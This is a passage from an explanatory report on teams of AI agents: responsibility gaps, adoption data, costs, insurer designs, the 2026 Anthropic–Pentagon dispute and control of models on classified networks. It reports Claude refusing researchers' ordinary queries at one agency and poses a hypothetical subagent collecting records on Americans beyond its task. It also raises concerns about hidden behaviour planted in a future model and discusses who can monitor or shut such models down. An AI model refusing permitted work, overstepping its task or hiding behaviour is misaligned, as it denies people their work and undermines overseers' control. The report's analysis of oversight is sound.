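Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow took the argument further in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then argued that none of the three candidates could be. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander who sends it out doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

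The first premise is the weakest. People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though he didn't know which child might run out. Similarly, X's managers knew that orchestrators sometimes choose badly, and they decided how much money theirs could move. If they took reasonable precautions and the loss happened anyway, it may be an accident for which nobody is to blame, like many others. Sparrow could reply that when a weapon selects a person to kill, the death is not an accident in the ordinary sense. His argument is therefore more persuasive for weapons than for lost deposits.

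A delegation chain also creates a gap in responsibility that doesn't depend on learning. X might reasonably use an open directory if every payment agent checked its recipients, Y might reasonably act on any account number if every lookup service returned only certain matches, and Z might reasonably return probable matches if its customers read the notes. All three systems could be perfectly predictable on their own and still lose the money together. Each company bears a little blame for not asking what the others assumed, but that blame may be much less than the harm seems to call for.

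Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, while Elish stressed that automation had left them little practice in flying by hand and then handed them control in an emergency. She drew on a small set of case histories, so we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

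No human acted between the tenant's instruction and the loss, so there seems to be no operator to blame. The blame could easily fall on the tenant, who gave the instruction and accepted the terms. If X responded by asking customers to confirm each payment, the tenant would see an account number she couldn't check and click "yes". She would look more responsible but have hardly any more control.

### Designing control so that someone remains answerable

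In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that humans can control a system without a person being involved at the moment it acts. They set two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, *tracing*, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

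The tenant's payment fails the tracking condition because Y's agent went ahead despite the doubtful match, which should have stopped it. A required field for the certainty of the match, and a rule that blocks large payments when the match is doubtful, would fix this without adding a human reviewer. To meet the tracing condition, X could make a manager responsible for approving suppliers, provided that she knows how often they fail and has the power to refuse them. Otherwise she would be another crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little ability to prevent.

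This is a good answer to Matthias for chains whose members are known in advance. It works less well when an orchestrator may choose any agent it finds, because nobody at X can understand the abilities of an agent they have never heard of. Anyone who accepts the two conditions should therefore oppose open-ended delegation where serious harm is possible. The conditions don't settle how serious the harm must be, or how well a system must respond to reasons before it counts as under control.

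### Decisions that a person should perhaps make anyway

Some people would object to delegating certain decisions even if the agents made fewer mistakes and someone was always held responsible for them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this objection to autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people because it can't understand the value of a life. On this view, people gravely affected by a decision have a right to consideration by someone who can understand what it means for them, so delegating it to a machine wrongs them whatever the result. This argument from dignity could extend to a prison sentence or the removal of a child from its parents, but it hardly applies to paying a deposit.

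The main reply is that the people affected also care about the result. Suppose officials decide 1,000 child-protection cases and get 80 wrong, while an agent would get 50 wrong. Insisting on human decisions then means 30 more mistakes, each of which may leave a child in danger or break up a family without cause. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued similarly about war, where he thinks machines might eventually obey the rules better than frightened or angry soldiers.

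Defenders of the dignity argument can accept these numbers and still think something is lost. A defendant might reasonably want a hearing before a judge even if a statistical formula would convict just as accurately. But the argument assumes that human decision-makers give people individual consideration, and an overworked official with two minutes for each file may not. The argument also applies to some decisions that a person formally makes. If an official signs an order after reading only an orchestrator's summary of its subagents' findings, the family may have had no more human consideration than if the agents had decided alone.

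## What slows companies that want to use teams of agents?

Most American companies don't use AI yet. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used it between December 2025 and early May 2026. A government working paper described by TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Both figures come from the same survey, which counts any use of AI in any business function, so a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs agents. Before November 2025 the survey covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older figures aren't comparable.

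Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used it around the turn of the year, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Workers report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

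The consulting firm McKinsey asked specifically about agents in its survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their employer was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The respondents' organisations are probably much keener on AI than the average firm, since nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used it. None of these surveys counts teams of agents, which Reid and colleagues found to be rare outside coding.

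Most companies have not reported higher profits from adopting AI. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. Saving time raises profit only if the company then sells more or spends less, and 14% of respondents said AI had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year.

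### More code than people can review

Programmers have gone furthest with agents. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

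That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, with coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a baseline. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate gains that build up over time. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools. The company set no limit on AI spending, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

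The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI reviewers took on much of the extra work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19% to about 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure does not count faults that nobody has noticed yet.

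Review is also limited in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, though people may have read some without leaving a comment. In AI research code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers covered less than 30% of pull requests from "fleet operators", the contributors whose work shows the most signs of automation. In early 2024, the rate was already only about 50% for this group, compared with 80% for other contributors, so agents explain only part of the gap.

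*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code produced with AI tools becomes finished software. The study used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and of releases by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, points out that the release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% increase in saved changes from the earlier tools.

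More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The study doesn't cover companies' internal software and can't measure quality directly. Releases may also contain more than they used to, in which case counting them understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage of production, assuming that both inputs have equal weight, the model gives

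Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is output, X is the work coming from AI and H is human effort on reviewing and finishing it. If X and H both start at 1 and H stays there, doubling X raises output by 21%. Even unlimited X raises it by only 26%. The elasticity comes from the same data that the model is meant to explain, so it summarises the bottleneck but doesn't prove what causes it.

A company whose reviewers are already busy will gain little from more agents that write code. It may gain more from agents that test changes or reject weak ones before a person sees them, although these agents may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code.

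### Reliability, cost and access

Many business processes need to be far more reliable than a successful demonstration suggests. If a payment process has 20 steps and the company can accept one failed payment in 100, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 times. METR's time horizons give little guidance about this level of reliability because they require success only half the time. Each extra agent usually adds a handoff that can fail, so it has to prevent more errors than it introduces.

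A company's AI costs can rise even as the price of AI falls. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose the price halves from $10 to $5 per million tokens, but a company replaces single answers of 20,000 tokens with a team of agents that uses a million tokens per attempt. The cost of an attempt rises from $0.20 to $5. If half the attempts fail and must be repeated, each completed task costs an average of $10, not including the cost of checking it.

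About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Some of the increase came from developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures omit. By April 2026, the company was spending roughly $19 per pull request, which is cheap if the change is useful and quick to review.

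Old systems are another obstacle. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. An agent needs a way into each system it works with. Adimulam and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for software to offer its functions to agents, with access controls and a record of each request. But someone still has to build that connection for an old claims database and explain the database's abbreviations to the agent. If the database has only one account with full access, the company can't easily give a subagent narrower permissions.

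Securing agents takes work even if no attack succeeds. A hijacked agent could reach every system it is connected to, so security staff have to examine, restrict and monitor each connection. The safest restrictions may also remove the access that made the agent useful.

Agents can make rare, expensive mistakes hard to insure against because one fault in a model can affect many companies at once. This matters to companies that use agents because suppliers' contracts leave them with most of the loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and set aside roughly $10 million. If all the companies use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Verisk, which drafts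 standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A company with such an exclusion has to bear the loss itself, buy separate cover or keep agents away from the work.

### When does a team of agents pay for itself?

Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to check and pay an invoice. The company considers giving the job to a team of agents, with a person reviewing each result. Its gain per invoice is

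gain = S − A − R − pL,

where S is the labour saved, A is the cost of the agents including failed attempts, R is the cost of review, p is the rate of additional serious errors compared with the employee, and L is the cost of each such error. In the starting case, S is $20, A is $2 and R is $4, for four minutes of review. One invoice in 500 goes to the wrong account, at a cost of $5,000, which averages $10 per invoice. All these figures are assumptions.

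| Case | Agents | Review | Errors | Gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 | $4 | $10 | $4 |
| Twice as many errors | $2 | $4 | $20 | −$6 |
| Review takes 10 minutes | $2 | $10 | $10 | −$2 |
| Review takes 10 minutes and halves the errors | $2 | $10 | $5 | $3 |
| No review, three times as many errors | $2 | $0 | $30 | −$12 |
| Agents cost three times as much | $6 | $4 | $10 | $0 |
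| Starting case, but an error costs $50 to fix | $2 | $4 | $0.10 | $13.90 |
| No review, three times as many errors, $50 each | $2 | $0 | $0.30 | $17.70 |

With four minutes of review, the company breaks even at about one serious error in 357 invoices. If the rate is one in 500, it breaks even with eight minutes of review. Dropping review is the worst choice in the table when an error costs $5,000 and the best when it costs $50.

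The same calculation gives the value of adding another agent. A checking agent that costs $1 per invoice and catches half the remaining errors raises the gain per invoice from $4 to $8. If it tends to miss the same errors as the other agents and catches only one in ten of those remaining, the $1 it saves only covers its cost, and the gain stays at $4.

A short trial can mislead the company. At one serious error in 250 invoices, the company loses $6 per invoice, yet a trial of 200 invoices has a 45% chance of containing no serious error. The company would need about 1,070 invoices in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point. It would also have to wait long enough for suppliers to complain about missing payments.

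### How an insurer might proceed

Regulated firms also have to show their regulator why they made a decision. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025) proposes a design for insurers in Austria and Germany that separates the agents that propose actions from those that permit them. Different agents handle capital, claims, fraud and underwriting (deciding which risks to insure and at what price).

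When a customer makes a claim, the claims agent proposes a payment between the contractual minimum and the policy's limit. The fraud agent scores the claim and flags it for further checks if the score is above a threshold. A compliance agent then blocks the action unless it meets the legal, environmental and governance rules. Finally, the orchestrator checks that the agents' decisions are compatible, for instance that the underwriting agent doesn't accept more risk than the insurer's capital can support. It can veto or delay an action, and its main job is to approve work rather than assign it.

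Staff can see only what their role requires. A call-centre employee might get a summary of a claim, while a compliance officer can read the audit logs. The system records every query.

Separating proposals from permission is sensible because a mistake by the claims agent then has to get past other checks before any money moves. But Kurz's formula assumes that the compliance agent always knows whether an action is allowed. A payment limit is easy to write as a rule, but even a lawyer can find indirect discrimination hard to recognise. The design is theoretical, with no reported test, and it appeared in the journal of its author's own institute. An insurer would still have to measure how often the compliance agent was wrong and decide which actions a person must approve.

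Companies usually begin with work that is easy to check and undo, for the reasons in the invoice example. An insurer might move through its tasks in this order:

| Task for the agents | How the insurer can check it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sort claim documents and list missing ones | Compare the list with the file | A few minutes to correct |
| Draft letters and summaries | An employee reads them against the file | Little, if the employee notices |
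| Pay small, routine claims | Fixed limits, then a review of a sample | Usually no more than the payment |
| Refuse claims or pay very large ones | Expert judgement, which the customer may dispute | A lawsuit, a large loss or a customer left without help |

An insurer can first have agents assess the same claims as its staff, without letting the agents act, and compare their decisions. This shows where they differ, though not always which is right. The insurer can then let agents pay claims under, say, $300, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. People should probably keep handling refusals for longer than payments of the same size. Wrongly paying a $300 claim costs the insurer $300, but wrongly refusing it may leave a customer without an urgent repair, and the insurer may never find out if the customer doesn't complain.

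## Who sets the terms when a state buys a commercial model?

A company that dislikes an AI supplier's terms can bargain or buy elsewhere. A government can also threaten the supplier's sales to other customers. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this in 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Much of the correspondence is public because the dispute went to court.

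### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

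Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

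Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

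Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department later conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

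### Two laws, two rulings

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require malice? | Yes | No, according to the majority; the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
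| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect in November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.

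The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. In September the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, a point on which the two courts disagree.

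Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly objected that a military operation would break its terms. What appear to be the same incidents look less serious in Lin's order. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a comment to a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security.

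On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

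Under the FASCSA designation, defence contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, though they can use it elsewhere. The department was on course to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, a statement that does not rule out other uses.

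### The case for the department

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for an operation, but software companies are unelected. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden missions, an officer would have to know which model was running before knowing what the law allowed him to do with it. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that stays inside critical systems while reserving control over lawful uses.

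The department's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander who needs a decision in minutes can't wait for a company's executives to agree.

In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either of the disputed uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. For the department, this shows that the dispute was about who decides how the model is used. But it also weakens the claim that the prohibitions put operations at risk, since a ban on something nobody plans to do would have little effect on them.

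Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company never had a veto. It could not see what the department did with Claude or stop it, so the prohibitions depended on the department keeping its word. The department had also worked under these terms for about two years without calling them a security risk, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This reply is weaker if no other model is good enough, or if every leading developer refuses the same use, because private companies would then be setting a limit on the state that no legislature had passed.

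### The case for the company

Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A developer has usually seen its model fail in far more ways than a buyer has. Hegseth himself called the company's concerns "understandable".

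Anthropic also argued that surveillance law has gaps because legislators did not write it with AI in mind. If an agency may lawfully buy location records and read public posts, a team of analysts might combine these into profiles of a few hundred people. A group of AI agents could do the same for millions without breaking any rule, because legislators assumed that no agency would have enough staff to do so.

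The department could answer that unreliability is a reason to warn the buyer and test the model, and that it does its own tests. Armed forces routinely accept imperfect equipment and know more than a software company about the alternatives. A prohibition based on today's error rates should also lapse when the model improves. Filling gaps in the law is Congress's job. A company can fill them only for its own customers, and it can change its policy, as Anthropic did in the same month when it dropped its promise to pause training.

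The department has the better argument about who should make military decisions, but Amodei never disputed that point. Its case for the designation is much weaker. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, and the department could have ended the contract. The designation went further and affected other companies' contracts. Michael justifies this by arguing that most of those companies develop weapons, so a model that can't help with weapons is a supply chain risk. But he described Anthropic's terms as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions at issue in the court record.

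Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, told the D.C. Circuit that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard can lead to a designation. A smaller developer might not survive the loss, so it would probably accept whatever terms the department offered.

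### What the June memorandum requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the lawsuits were in progress. It covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source AI from varied suppliers, and building systems in-house where commercial ones don't fit. *Assurance* covers reliability, testing and control. Under *accountability*, commanders and agency heads remain responsible, and the memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

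That last prohibition doesn't address Anthropic's concern about surveillance on a scale that current law may permit. The civil liberties group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could also disable a system with that approval. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, reads as though it could.

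Claude Gov already met the technical part of this rule, because Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. It is less clear whether a model that learned in training to refuse certain requests meets the rule. Its refusals do prevent some uses, but nobody at the company intervenes when a request is made, and the department can check for refusals before it approves the model.

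The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes their work as subcontractors. The clause does not mention companies that restrict how agencies use their models, and the document does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". An agency could still argue that a supplier who keeps insisting on restrictions is obstructing adoption, and the supplier could reply that one open disagreement over terms is not a repeated pattern. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that lost a contract would have to rely on other law.

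Systems must also be *controllable*, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. A joint strategy for managing AI's risks was due the same day. Some test methods may stay classified, so outsiders may never learn how strict they are. The memorandum also orders a revision of the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

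Finally, it repealed National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy from October 2024, along with the guidance issued under it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* says the older policy set up frameworks for governing AI and partnerships for its responsible use. A companion framework prohibited some uses and required risk assessments for others. The White House fact sheet says the old policy imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum orders a replacement policy for national security systems within 90 days, and a classified annex. How much protection the repeal removed depends on what those documents contain.

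### The agreements for classified networks

In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet lists the number of companies but doesn't name them. OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal in February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's limits are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July. The principles state that OpenAI's defence contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. As written, the first two exclusions cover both of the uses that Anthropic refused.

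The department accepted these terms from one company and punished another for similar ones. This is puzzling, especially after Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" wording in every contract. The exclusions may cover only what law or department policy already forbids, in which case they add no restrictions and might not outlast a change of policy. Who interprets them may also matter. If software ranks targets and a separate program fires, the department and the company could disagree about whether the ranking software "directs" the weapon. Amodei offered a third explanation in an internal memo that later leaked. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said the department disliked Anthropic for failing to support Trump and for favouring regulation. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo on the day of the ban, so his account needs independent support.

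Google's public principles are less specific. In February 2025 the company removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles now make a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That commitment could allow a lawful use that OpenAI's terms exclude, although Google may accept narrower limits in a particular contract.

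### Who can correct a model its maker cannot see?

The evidence in the California case shows how moving a model to a defence network changes who controls it. The table compares the public version of Claude with Claude Gov.

| Job | Public Claude | Claude Gov on a defence network |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Anthropic's safeguards work in real time | A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can see neither prompts nor scores |
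| Step in during use | Anthropic's safeguards can, in some cases | The monitor can't, so the department or its contractors must |
| Approve a new model for use | Anthropic | Cloud providers and the department, after their own tests |
| Repair a fault in the model | Anthropic | Anthropic trains a replacement, which the department must approve |
| Switch the model off | Anthropic | The department or its contractors |

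Suppose an orchestrator on a classified network is looking for links between foreign suspects, and one of its subagents begins collecting records on Americans. The monitor may give the prompts a high risk score, but this helps only if someone in the department reads the scores. The staff in charge can immediately cut off the subagent's database access. They can also rewrite its instructions, though the model may not follow them reliably.

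If the fault is in the model, only Anthropic can retrain it to remove the fault. Its engineers would need examples, which may be classified. The department could have cleared engineers examine them, or it could write a description without the secret details, though this might also leave out the cause. Anthropic would then supply a new model for the cloud provider and the department to test. Until they finished, the department would have to use the faulty model under tighter limits or do without it.

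Warnings from the developer to the department face the same problem. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in its public models, it could replace them quickly but could only advise the department to do the same. OpenAI's plan to stop a misbehaving agent within about an hour depends on its staff seeing the alert. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include detection, analysis and recovery, but no other provision in its public text uses the term or makes anyone responsible for it. The contract therefore needs to specify who reads the logs, how soon the department must tell the developer about a fault, and who can order a shutdown at night.

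The department still feared that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that the theoretical possibility of updates was enough for the D.C. Circuit. Lin thought the department's own tests answered the concern about hidden behaviour, since the department had offered no evidence that they would fail. Tests can miss rare faults, as in the earlier invoice example, but that is true for every supplier's models, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

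Switching suppliers was slow even for a department determined to do it. The ban came in February, and the department was still moving classified work to other suppliers in September. In the meantime, the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. News reports in April also described the NSA deploying Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon defended the designation in court.

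NSPM-11 requires agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers, which is meant to reduce this dependence. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace a company that withdraws or loses the department's trust. It helps less against faults that models from different companies share. A replacement also has to work with the same databases, tools and permissions, and has to be tested with them. An agency that wants to be able to stop using a model overnight therefore has to keep a tested substitute ready and pay for both.

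## How do civilian agencies and intelligence services adopt agents?

Once a government has bought a model, each agency must decide which work its staff can hand over to it. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a pension or deports them, that person can't go to a competitor, as a company's customer might. In the United States, civilian agencies follow published rules for using AI in such decisions. The intelligence services are exempt from most of these rules, and the public learns about their plans mainly from officials' speeches.

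Most government use of AI so far probably involves chatbots. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of over 3.4 million AI users across government in May 2026, due partly to cheap access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That is more than the government's civilian workforce, so the figure must include military staff or count some people twice.

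### What counts as high-impact AI

The main rules for civilian agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage themselves. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025. It defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency applies the rules in four steps:

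1. It checks the use against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits, assessing asylum seekers and hiring federal staff.
2. If an official thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition, the official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency publishes a summary.
3. For every high-impact use, the agency carries out seven minimum practices.
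4. If a use doesn't comply, the agency stops it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line.

The seven practices begin with a test before use and a written impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system examines the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public comment.

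OMB's rules cover AI systems at every level of autonomy but have no separate provisions for agents that delegate. An agency without access to a model can test it by sending queries and checking the answers, but this would reveal little about an orchestrator whose subagents can change records in a live database. OMB requires a new assessment after a significant modification, which includes any update that makes earlier tests misleading. Replacing an agent's underlying model could easily qualify, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether such a replacement counts as a significant modification.

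Agencies can avoid the practices in two main ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has approved it, and people can opt in or out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

Chief AI officers have two jobs that can conflict. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", but they also decide who can skip the safeguards.

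### When a human reviewer changes the classification

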